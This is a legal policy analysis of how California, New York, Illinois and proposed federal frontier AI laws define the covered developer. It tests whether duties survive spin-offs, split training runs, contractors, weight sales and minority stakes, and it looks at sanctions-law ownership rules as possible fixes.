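# Defining the covered developer in frontier AI law so that duties survive corporate restructuring

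## Whom frontier AI laws regulate and why corporate structure matters

A frontier AI law places safety duties on the companies that train the largest and most capable AI models. Most of these duties concern disclosure. A company must publish how it manages the risk of a catastrophe, report serious incidents to the state and, in Illinois, pay an outsider to check its compliance. Every such law needs to define who owes these duties. A covered developer is any person or group that owes them, whatever term the statute uses.

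Three American states have enacted laws of this kind. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's legislature rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine compares the three laws in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and describes them as a common template that has in effect become a national standard. A weakness in the definition they share therefore affects all three.

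The definition of a covered developer matters because a statute places its duties on a legal person, and companies can create, divide, merge and dissolve legal persons largely at will. A firm that trains a very large model this year may, by next year, move its laboratory into a subsidiary, spin it off, sell the model or hire a contractor to do the training. Whether the duties then apply to whoever takes over the work depends on the statute's wording and a few rules of company law.

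### Some company law

A company has separate legal personality, which means that it owns property, signs contracts and owes duties in its own name. Limited liability means that its shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but do not owe the company's debts. Both rules also apply when the shareholder is a company. A parent company controls another company, called a subsidiary, usually by holding most of the subsidiary's voting shares. Affiliates are companies linked by a chain of control, such as a parent and its subsidiary or two subsidiaries of the same parent.

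In a spin-off, a parent company puts part of its business into a separate company and gives that company's shares to its own shareholders. The two companies have the same owners at first, but neither controls the other. In an asset sale, a company sells specific assets, such as a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), its code and its computing contracts. The seller continues to exist, and the buyer generally takes the assets without the seller's past obligations unless the contract or a statute provides otherwise.

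By default, a parent company is not responsible for its subsidiary's legal duties. If a subsidiary fails to file a report required by statute, the state has a claim against the subsidiary. It has no claim against the parent unless the legislature extended the duty to the parent or a court applies an exception such as veil piercing, in which judges disregard the subsidiary's separate legal status and hold its owners liable.

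Firms put projects into subsidiaries to bring in outside investors, save tax or keep one venture's debts away from the rest of the business. A safety duty can lapse in the process without anyone having planned it, so drafters have to consider ordinary reorganizations as well as deliberate evasion.

### The shared definitions

The three acts define their key term, "large frontier developer", in layers. A company is a large frontier developer only if it is a frontier developer, which depends on whether it has trained a frontier model. These definitions all rest on the word "person".

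California's legislators left "person" undefined. It is not among the definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines it to include individuals, partnerships, joint ventures, corporations, limited liability companies and several others, ending with any other nongovernmental organization or "group of persons acting in concert". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats this list almost exactly (New York has "business trust", Illinois has "business, trust"). The words about acting in concert could matter a good deal because they at least permit the argument that several companies working together are one person, though neither act defines the phrase.

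In all three states, a company's "affiliates" are the persons that control it, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it, whether directly or through intermediaries. None of the acts defines "control".

A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer chip performs. A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would reach 10^26 operations in about 116 days. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

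California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model and who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on it. Because intended use counts, a company can become a frontier developer during its training run. The Illinois General Assembly used the present tense, covering a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, and left out the words about intention.

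A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Suppose a laboratory earns $40 million a year and has trained a model above the compute threshold. On its own, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. If a retailer with $30 billion in sales owns it, it is a large frontier developer, because the retailer's sales count too. The duties still fall on the laboratory, because the acts include affiliates only in the revenue total.

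New York's act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

### Which duties bind whom

Most of the duties refer to catastrophic risk. The acts define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A critical safety incident is, roughly, one where such harm has happened, where theft of the weights or loss of control of a model has injured or killed someone,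 or where a model has deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

| Duty | Whom it binds | Differences between the states |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Every frontier developer | None of substance |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
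| Alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer | None of substance |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | None of substance |
| Not silence or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers | Every frontier developer | California and Illinois only |
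| Write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Illinois from January 2028 |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments to the transparency report | Large frontier developers | Machine-readable format in Illinois |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use of models, every three months by default | Large frontier developers | New York's and Illinois's agencies must agree to a different schedule |
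| Run an anonymous internal channel for staff concerns | Large frontier developers | California and Illinois only |
| File a disclosure statement that covers ownership | Large frontier developers | New York and Illinois only |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large frontier developers | Illinois only, from January 2028 or 90 days after first qualifying, if later |

The scheme centres on the frontier AI framework, a public document in which the developer describes its approach to ten topics. These include the capability thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the security of unreleased weights, its use of outside evaluators and the risks from unreleased models that it uses internally. Once a developer has published a framework, it is legally required to follow it. The basic transparency report that every frontier developer must provide covers much less. Its seven items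 are the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use.

A frontier developer's obligations therefore depend heavily on the revenue threshold. A developer that falls below it is still subject to the seven-item report, incident reporting and, in two states, the whistleblower rules. It no longer has to meet the requirements for the framework, the risk summaries and the audit. The main civil penalty clauses also stop applying to it, because in all three acts they cover only large frontier developers, even for failures to report an incident.

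### Why there is a size test

California's earlier bill, SB 1047 of 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and had no revenue test. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting among other things that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so.

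SB 53 kept the compute threshold and added a revenue threshold. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 2025 hearing, two tiers let the state put the more stringent obligations on "better-resourced" developers while every frontier developer keeps a baseline of reporting and whistleblower protection. The legislature's findings in the act describe tracking the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The committee lists the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns.

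Revenue is also a practical measure. The act directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether a company can tell in advance that a definition covers it, whether the determination is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. Annual revenue meets these criteria fairly well, because accountants already calculate it and listed companies publish it. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The enacted version leaves any change to the legislature, so correcting a mistake in the wording could require a new statute.

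*More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from the weeks before the bill's final passage, argues against the revenue test because the $500 million threshold counts company-wide revenue, whether or not it comes from AI. By the post's count, about 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems, retailers and manufacturers, had sales above that figure in 2024. Any of them that trained a frontier model would owe the full set of duties, while a startup with little revenue could train an equally powerful model and owe only the basic ones. The post argues that a developer's sales are irrelevant if the legislature is worried about what a model can do. It also raises the standard economic objections that thresholds distort growth just below the line, as France's fifty-employee rule does, and can favour large buyers who outsource the regulated activity to smaller, exempt firms.

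The 9,100 figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a retailer that never trains a frontier model has no duties under the law, and by the post's own account nearly all such companies will license models from others. The complaint about low-revenue developers is harder to answer. Revenue measures last year's sales, but a new laboratory pays for its training runs with investors' money and may sell nothing for years. The legislature more or less conceded this point in its findings, stating that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. The remark about outsourcing is the most relevant to corporate structure, because it describes a large company having the work done by another legal entity to which the strict duties do not apply.

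### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose a different approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that a frontier AI statute should apply to large AI developers as organizations, rather than depend mainly on a model's properties or uses.

Much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is that training compute is a weak proxy for danger. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, a model whose strength came from reinforcement learning and from the time it spent reasoning before it answered. The smaller o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Counting the operations is also difficult. It is unclear whether the count should include the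 compute used to generate synthetic training data, a run that failed and restarted from a checkpoint, or learning that continues after release. It is also unclear whether a cheap new model is covered if it uses a far more efficient architecture that a covered model discovered. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions have many possible answers, that different states may choose different ones, and that companies will have an incentive to pick whichever keeps them below the threshold.

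They also point to dangers that do not lie in any single model. A developer might guard an important algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model. A rule that covers only individual models above a certain size misses these dangers, but a rule about the developer's conduct can cover them.

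Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI with medicines and finance. American regulators approve drugs product by product, because drug development is slow and a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Much financial regulation applies to the institution instead, because products change quickly and a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like finance. They find regulating uses of AI even less appealing than regulating products. Under HB 1709, a Texas bill they examine, a small business that advertised a job on social media might plausibly have had to write an algorithmic impact assessment.

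Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would cover any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the prior calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer it as an illustration and say that legislators could change the figure, count only spending on compute, or combine tests. The clause seems better than the state laws' revenue threshold in one respect, because research spending tracks what a company is doing with AI, so a well-funded laboratory without sales would still be covered. Like the state laws, though, a rule for the biggest developers will not reach firms well behind the frontier if highly dangerous capabilities spread to them, a limit that Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge.

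The state laws fall between the two approaches. They assign the heavier duties based on a model property and revenue, but many of those duties, such as internal governance and the security of weights, concern the organization. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe such mixed designs as a possible intermediate step.

Moving the trigger from the model to the company replaces the problem of deciding what counts as one model with that of deciding what counts as one company. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves raise the objection that a sophisticated developer might divide its research spending among several entities so that none crosses the threshold. With their sample figure, a developer that spends $1.8 billion a year could split the work between two companies at $900 million each. Read literally, the clause would then cover neither, because it is based on what each entity spends and does not mention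 affiliates.

They reply that the law already has techniques for dealing with this kind of evasion. Besides veil piercing, they name substantive consolidation, in which a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of related companies; the integrated enterprise test in labor law, which treats nominally separate firms as a single employer; and the common control tests of banking regulation. They expect such techniques to work even better for frontier AI. Few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier, so they think bad-faith evasion by one of them would be "particularly obvious".

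That reply combines two claims. The first is that doctrines from other fields will carry over to a statutory threshold for AI developers. The second is that regulators will notice when a well-known firm restructures to escape the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the argument one paragraph and cite no case in which an agency or court has applied any of these doctrines to an AI developer. Both claims can be tested, because sanctions, export control, tax and banking authorities have dealt for decades with companies that split themselves up.

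## Testing current definitions against common restructurings

A hypothetical example group, made up of a parent company P and a laboratory L, is enough to test the state definitions. P had $900 million in revenue last year and has many small shareholders, none of whom controls it. P owns all of L, which has no revenue and trains a foundation model using 1.8 × 10^26 operations.

Before any restructuring, L is a large frontier developer in all three states because its model exceeds the threshold of 10^26 operations and P's revenue is counted with its own. L owes every duty and P owes none, even though P pays for the training and could close the laboratory at any time.

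The table applies the most literal reading of the state texts to five changes that P might make.

| Change | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer? | Duties that lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two subsidiaries each do half the training | Perhaps nobody in California; arguably the group in New York and Illinois | Only if the group counts as one person | Possibly all |
| P spins L off to its shareholders | L | No, once P's revenue stops counting | Framework, risk summaries, audit and the other upper-tier duties |
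| P cuts its stake to 49 percent but keeps an exclusive licence and names the chief executive | L | Only if P still has "control" | The same upper-tier duties, if P lacks control |
| An outside contractor trains the model for P | The contractor, and P if ordering a run counts as initiating it | P would be; the contractor depends on its own revenue | Possibly all of P's |
| L sells the weights to a new company, N | L, but not N | L still is | Nearly all future duties concerning that model |

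### Two subsidiaries split the training

Suppose P sets up two laboratories, L1 and L2. L1 trains the model for 0.9 × 10^26 operations, saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights partway through training) and passes it to L2, which trains it for another 0.9 × 10^26. The same engineers can do both training runs on the same chips. Only the company that employs them and contracts for the computing time changes.

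The finished model is a frontier model, because that definition depends on the total computing power that went into the model, whoever supplied it. But in the California text, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier developer's model must be one "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. L1 and L2 each used 0.9 × 10^26 operations, so neither crossed it alone. The act adds affiliates' revenue together but has no equivalent rule for their computing power. Read literally, the act leaves a frontier model without a frontier developer, and nobody owes even the seven-item transparency report.

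California's attorney general could reply that L2 must count the whole 1.8 × 10^26, because the total includes the original training run as well as later modifications, and L2 took over a half-trained model. But this reading would also cover any company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, since the original run would count as its own. The condition about what "the person has used" looks designed to exclude such companies.

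A better argument is that P itself initiated the training and intended the full 1.8 × 10^26 operations to go into it. P's board papers would probably show a plan for one run. A court would still have to accept that a parent "uses" computing power that its subsidiaries buy and operate. The argument is also harder to make in Illinois, where the legislature left out the words about intention.

Larger training runs must be split among more subsidiaries to avoid the threshold. A run of 10^27 operations would need ten, each using exactly 10^26, because the threshold applies only above that figure. A company would struggle to explain ten subsidiaries passing a checkpoint from one to the next as ordinary business, but it might be able to explain two.

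P could also divide the work so that no single model crosses the threshold. L1 would train a first model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and use it to generate training data, and L2 would train a second model on that data with another 0.9 × 10^26. The state acts do not specify whether the operations used to train the first model, or to generate the data, count toward the second. Ball and Ramakrishnan raised synthetic data as a counting problem for a single developer. A corporate group could also use it to keep operations out of the total, and adding up affiliates' computing power would not resolve the problem unless the law also specified which operations belong to which model. The second model may well be weaker than one trained in a single run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations, a drawback that passing on a checkpoint does not have.

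### P spins off the laboratory

After the spin-off, L remains a frontier developer because it "has trained" a frontier model. But L has no sales of its own, so it falls out of the upper tier once P's revenue stops counting. It may then stop following its safety framework, and the main penalty clauses no longer apply to it, even though the model is just as capable as before.

This result depends on P having dispersed shareholders. If a founder held 60 percent of P's votes, the founder would also receive 60 percent of L, and the companies would stay under common control. P's revenue would then keep L in the upper tier, even if the spin-off paperwork were identical.

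The state acts also do not specify the date on which a company must be an affiliate, although they count revenue from the preceding calendar year. Suppose the spin-off takes effect on June 30, 2027, and P earns its $900 million evenly through each year.

- If only current affiliates count, L leaves the upper tier on June 30, 2027.
- If companies that were affiliates during the preceding year count, but only for revenue earned while affiliated, L stays in for the rest of 2027 on the strength of P's 2026 revenue. It leaves on January 1, 2028, because the half-year of shared ownership in 2027 contributes only $450 million.
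- If such companies count with their full-year revenue, L stays in until the end of 2028.

The earliest and latest dates are eighteen months apart. In Illinois, where the duty to publish a framework starts in January 2028, L would never have to publish one under two of the three readings.

### P keeps 49 percent and most of the influence

P now sells 51 percent of L to several investors but keeps an exclusive licence to the model and the right to name L's chief executive. L is still a frontier developer, but whether it is a large frontier developer depends entirely on the meaning of "control", which is undefined.

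P no longer controls L if control means owning most of the votes, but it very likely does if control means the power to direct what a company does. P chooses the person who runs L and, as the only licensee, is L's only customer for the model. P can also win shareholder votes with its 49 percent when the other shareholders are scattered, because some of them will not vote and 49 percent is a majority of the votes cast whenever turnout is below 98 percent.

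The wording of "affiliate" in the three acts closely follows federal securities regulations, which also define "control" as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, by contract or otherwise. A court might borrow that definition. P's lawyers would answer that the three legislatures copied the definition of "affiliate" but left out the well-known definition of "control" that accompanies it.

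If P does not control L, only L's own revenue counts, and P can influence that too. P might earn $700 million a year from products built on the model and pay L $60 million for the licence, in which case only the $60 million would be L's revenue. P could reduce it further by providing computing time in place of part of the fee, or by buying new shares in L, since money invested in L is not revenue.

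New York's disclosure statement may not reveal an arrangement like this one. The New York State Senate text requires a large frontier developer to list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it if the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held. If either is publicly traded, the list covers only those who own 50 percent or more. A private laboratory with a publicly traded parent appears to meet both conditions, and the act does not say which list it must file. If the shorter list applies, the laboratory no longer has to name P once P's stake falls from 100 percent to 49 percent.

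A more basic problem is that only large frontier developers file the statement. L counts as large only if P controls it, so the state would receive information about L's owners only after someone had accepted that P controlled it.

### A contractor trains the model

P can also leave L out and hire an outside contractor, K, to train the model to P's specification. Suppose K has $200 million in revenue and no affiliates. K is a frontier developer because it trained a frontier model using the necessary computing power, but it is not a large one.

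P's position depends on the word "initiated". In ordinary English, a company that designs a project, pays for it and tells a contractor to begin has initiated it. On that reading P is a frontier developer and, with $900 million in revenue, a large one. But the phrase "has trained, or initiated the training of" can also be read as covering two stages of the same company's work, so that duties apply to a developer during a run as well as after it. Only K would then be covered, and no company would be required to have a safety framework. The California and New York texts also raise the same problem as in the split run, because they require P itself to have "used" the computing power or intended to use it.

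The acts don't limit coverage to one developer per model, so both companies could be covered. That would be safer, because K knows how the training went and P decides who gets the model and how well to guard it. If K alone is covered, it must report critical safety incidents involving a model it no longer operates.

The definition of "deploy" leaves another gap. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, but the definition excludes a handover whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model. If P plans to continue training the model, K can deliver the weights without publishing a report. P can then finish the model and release it to the public, and if P is not a frontier developer, it doesn't have to publish a report either.

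### L sells the weights

L sells the model's weights to N, a new company with no revenue. In California and New York, L remains a frontier developer because it "has trained" the model and the laws set no end date. L also remains a large frontier developer because P still owns it. L must therefore still have a framework, but the framework must cover only L's own frontier models, and L has sold its only one.

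N has never trained a frontier model or initiated the training of one, so it can offer the model to the public without a transparency report, use it internally without sending the state a risk summary, and have a critical safety incident without reporting it. Light fine-tuning would not change this on the likelier reading, because the computing power N used would stay far below the threshold. The sale probably counts as a deployment by L, so L would have to issue one last report before handing over the weights.

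N could be a wholly owned subsidiary of P. The sale would then move the weights from one P subsidiary to another while the same people kept running the model. N would be an affiliate of L, but the definition counts only affiliates' revenue. Under the literal text, the sale would end nearly every duty attached to the model's future use. Of the five changes, this one seems the easiest to carry out and the most damaging to the law's purpose.

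Illinois's definition is also written in the present tense, so L might fall outside it as soon as the training ends. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would exempt every developer between training runs. But a seller could still make an argument in Illinois that the wording in California and New York doesn't support.

New York comes closest to dealing with the sale. A large frontier developer must renew its disclosure statement whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred, so L would have to file again. The statement need not name the buyer, although the state's AI office can demand more information. The act also provides for sanctions against "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure statement, which is wide enough to include N. But N would have a good defence, because the act never defines a large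 frontier *model* and refers to a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers.

### How far "acting in concert" reaches

The New York and Illinois definitions suggest that several companies "acting in concert" can be one person. If so, a group can train a model as one person, and its members' computing power counts as that person's.

The phrase fits the split run well, since L1 and L2 carry out a single plan under common ownership and have together used 1.8 × 10^26 operations. It fits the sale to a sister company almost as well, since L and N, as a group, have trained the model and still operate it. The contractor case is harder because P and K cooperate, but so do any customer and supplier. If an ordinary contract were enough, the cloud provider and the firm that labelled the data might also be part of the developer. After a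 true spin-off or a sale to an independent buyer, there may be no concerted action left.

A court would have reasons to read the phrase narrowly even inside a corporate group. A parent and a subsidiary that work together on a model would nearly always be acting in concert, so they would already be one person with one revenue figure. The separate rule that adds affiliates' revenue would then add little, and courts generally avoid readings that leave part of a statute without a purpose. However, the phrase appears in the same list as "joint venture" and "syndicate", which both describe several firms carrying out one project. Covering L1 and L2 would be a modest extension of those words, while treating every parent and subsidiary as one developer would be a large one.

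Enforcement would be awkward in either case. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A group has no money of its own, so its members would have to pay, but the act does not say whether each member owes the whole penalty. It also does not say which member must publish the framework.

California's law has no such phrase, so the state's attorney general would have to argue that P initiated the training or ask a court to disregard the subsidiaries' separate legal personality.

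### Mergers that enlarge the group

Restructuring can also increase the revenue counted under a definition. In March 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI bought the social network X, and in February 2026 Musk's rocket and satellite company SpaceX bought xAI. These deals put xAI, a young laboratory with modest sales, in the same corporate group as X, which has billions of dollars in annual revenue, mainly from advertising, and then the still larger SpaceX.

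These deals may have changed the companies' legal relationship less than they seem to. The New York and Illinois definitions count an individual as a "person", so companies that Musk controlled were already affiliates of one another. But a regulator would have had to show that he controlled each one, partly from the records of private companies and without a definition of control. After the mergers, the regulator can follow the chain of subsidiaries. It would still have to show that Musk controls Tesla, which is outside that chain and which he runs with a minority of its shares.

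SpaceX bought xAI about a month after California's act took effect. If a company counts only when it was an affiliate in the preceding calendar year, the purchase would not have brought SpaceX's revenue into xAI's total until 2027. This made no practical difference to xAI, since X's revenue was enough, but a laboratory with no revenue and a large new owner could go most of a year without the upper-tier duties. This delay comes from the same reading that keeps a spun-off laboratory covered for longer.

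A merger can change who owes the duties as well as how large the developer is. While the laboratory remains a separate subsidiary, it alone is the developer. If its owner absorbs it and the laboratory no longer exists as a company, the owner generally takes on its obligations and becomes the developer for any later training.

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Several proposals in Congress would define the developer differently. The earliest was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million, whereas the state laws use revenue only for the upper tier. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* adds that the $50 million included affiliates' revenue.

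*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on LessWrong, objects that this gave an "off-ramp" to large developers with no revenue, and names Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence as the obvious example. The company raised billions of dollars from investors before it had a product to sell. The spun-off L would be in the same position.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the draft's frontier model provisions as a separate bill on July 23, seven weeks after the draft appeared, according to a second LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*. This bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers.

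| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months, with affiliates | AI development spending over 36 months, with affiliates | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

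The spending test resembles the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, and the revenue minimum for the large tier is low, averaging under $17 million a year. But a developer must meet both tests. A laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, so low revenue would still keep a developer out of the higher tiers, though not out of the bill's coverage.

Read literally, the bill's definition of "affiliate" covers only companies linked through an intermediary. A company is an affiliate if it "controls another entity through an intermediary", or if "such intermediary" links it to the other company as a subsidiary or under common control. Suppose L has spent $1.2 billion on AI development over three years and P owns L directly. P is then not L's affiliate, so L has no countable revenue and is not a large frontier developer, even though nobody has restructured anything.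 If P put a holding company between itself and L, P would become an affiliate and L would move up to the large tier.

This is almost certainly a drafting mistake. The state laws cover control "directly or indirectly", and a model federal statute by Ball, the co-author of the entity-based proposal, also includes direct control. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the tiers as "measured with affiliates" and does not mention an exception for direct owners. The bill's numbered list of definitions also contains cross-references to lettered subsections, another sign of haste. A court might correct the mistake to avoid an absurd result, but the text would support a company contesting a large penalty. The bill also does not define "control" or "entity", and an individual such as Musk, who links companies by owning them personally, may not be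 an entity.

The bill handles timing better than the state laws. It tests each developer on the first day of every month against the previous 36 months, so a laboratory's own past spending still counts after it leaves its parent. Spending that P paid for directly might not count, because the bill does not say whether to include a former affiliate's figures. The bill also gives a developer at least 90 days after it "first qualifies" as large to publish a framework and hire an auditor. If L moved its staff and chips into a newly formed company that then trained the next model, that company could argue that the 90 days had started again.

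The bill does little about the split run or the sale of weights. It adds up affiliates' revenue and spending but not their computing power, and it lacks New York's language about acting in concert. N would still not be a frontier developer after buying the weights. The consequences would be worse than under state law, because the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier developer's use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes this power as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on that ground. If N had the model, the Secretary would apparently have no one to address the order to.

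The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the bill's regulations, could not close these gaps by changing the thresholds, because the bill allowed the computing, revenue and spending figures to be raised but not lowered. The July bill would also have barred states from imposing new obligations on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, so a developer outside the federal definition might not have been covered by state law either.

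### The proposals of late 2026

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the powers the revised bill would give the government with those in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It does not compare the bills' definitions. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a mistake in the federal definition would matter less than under the July text, at least in states with a law of their own. The missing reference to direct control is a fault in the July text, and anyone judging a later version should check that clause before the tiers.

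The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3, would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. A licensing system could handle the sale of weights more easily than the state laws do if the duty to seek approval falls on whoever releases the model. If the duty falls only on the company that trained the model, N is again not covered. Requiring approval before release would also not cover a model that P keeps for internal use.

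The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. It would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop them. How well such limits work depends heavily on what counts as one company. If each subsidiary had its own limit on computing power, P could double its allowance by forming a second laboratory.

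The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If "developer" meant only L, an injured person could normally recover no more than L owned, and P could keep L's assets small. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is long enough for a group to reorganize first.

The wording is still open. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) referred to "frontier labs" without defining the term, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text from experts and safety leaders.

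## Setting an ownership threshold and adding up stakes

The three state acts and the July text of the FRONTIER Act all depend on whether one company controls another, but none of them defines control. The simplest fix is to treat two companies as affiliates if one owns at least a stated percentage of the other. Anyone with the share registers can then work out whether two companies are affiliates.

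Besides choosing a percentage, a drafter must decide whether to add together different owners' stakes, how to trace ownership through intermediate companies, and whether to count options, trusts and relatives' holdings. American sanctions law and tax law settle these points differently.

### The Treasury's 50 Percent Rule

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury's sanctions agency, keeps a list of blocked persons, the people and companies whose property Americans must freeze and with whom they generally may not do business. A blocked person could otherwise get around the list by trading through an unlisted company, so OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property ...* (2014) treats a company as blocked, even if it is unlisted, when blocked persons own 50 percent or more of it "in the aggregate, directly or indirectly".

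To apply the rule, a bank or exporter starts at the top of the ownership chain and works down:

1. Find the company's direct owners and pick out the blocked persons among them.
2. Add up their stakes.
3. If the total is 50 percent or more, the company is a blocked person, and everything it owns counts in full at the next level down.
4. If the total is less than 50 percent, the company is not blocked, and its own holdings count for nothing.

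For the last step, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* explains that later calculations exclude the holdings of a company below the ownership threshold, rather than attributing a fraction of them to the minority owner.

Suppose a sanctioned person, S, owns 50 percent of company A, which owns 50 percent of B, which owns 50 percent of C. A is blocked because S owns half of it. B is blocked because A, now a blocked person, owns half of it, and C is blocked for the same reason. Multiplying the percentages, however, gives S only 25 percent of B and 12.5 percent of C.

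Suppose S owns 25 percent of A and a second sanctioned person, T, owns another 25 percent. Together they own 50 percent, so A is blocked, even if S and T have no connection to each other. If A owns half of B, B is blocked as well, although S and T each have an economic share of only 12.5 percent in B.

Until August 2014, OFAC did not add the stakes of different blocked persons together. According to White & Case's *OFAC Issues Revised Guidance Aggregation Ownership Interests*, OFAC's 2008 guidance covered a company in which a single blocked person held 50 percent, and the agency informally advised that several smaller stakes did not trigger the rule. Three blocked persons with 33 percent each could therefore have owned 99 percent of a company without triggering the rule.

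Multiplying stakes sometimes covers a company that the blocking rule does not. Suppose S owns 49 percent of A, A owns 80 percent of B, and S owns the other 20 percent of B directly. S then has an economic share of 59.2 percent in B (0.49 × 80, plus 20), but B is not blocked. S's stake in A is just below the threshold, so A's 80 percent stake in B is excluded and only S's direct 20 percent counts.

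The step-by-step method seems better for an AI statute, because a majority owner can usually appoint the board at each level and so pass instructions down the chain. If P owned 60 percent of a holding company that owned 60 percent of L, P could in practice decide how L trains its models. Multiplying the stakes would give P only 36 percent of L, and adding a second holding company, also 60 percent owned, would cut that to 21.6 percent. A law that multiplied stakes would therefore let a group reduce its counted ownership by adding layers while keeping control.

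The rule on adding different owners' stakes is harder to borrow. OFAC adds the stakes of owners on its list. Without such a list, the stakes in every company would add up to 100 percent, so an AI statute would have to name a class of owners whose stakes count together. That class could be companies in the same corporate group, large frontier developers, or owners who have agreed to vote together. The first is the least controversial. If two P subsidiaries each own 30 percent of L, a drafter would want P to count as owning 60 percent.

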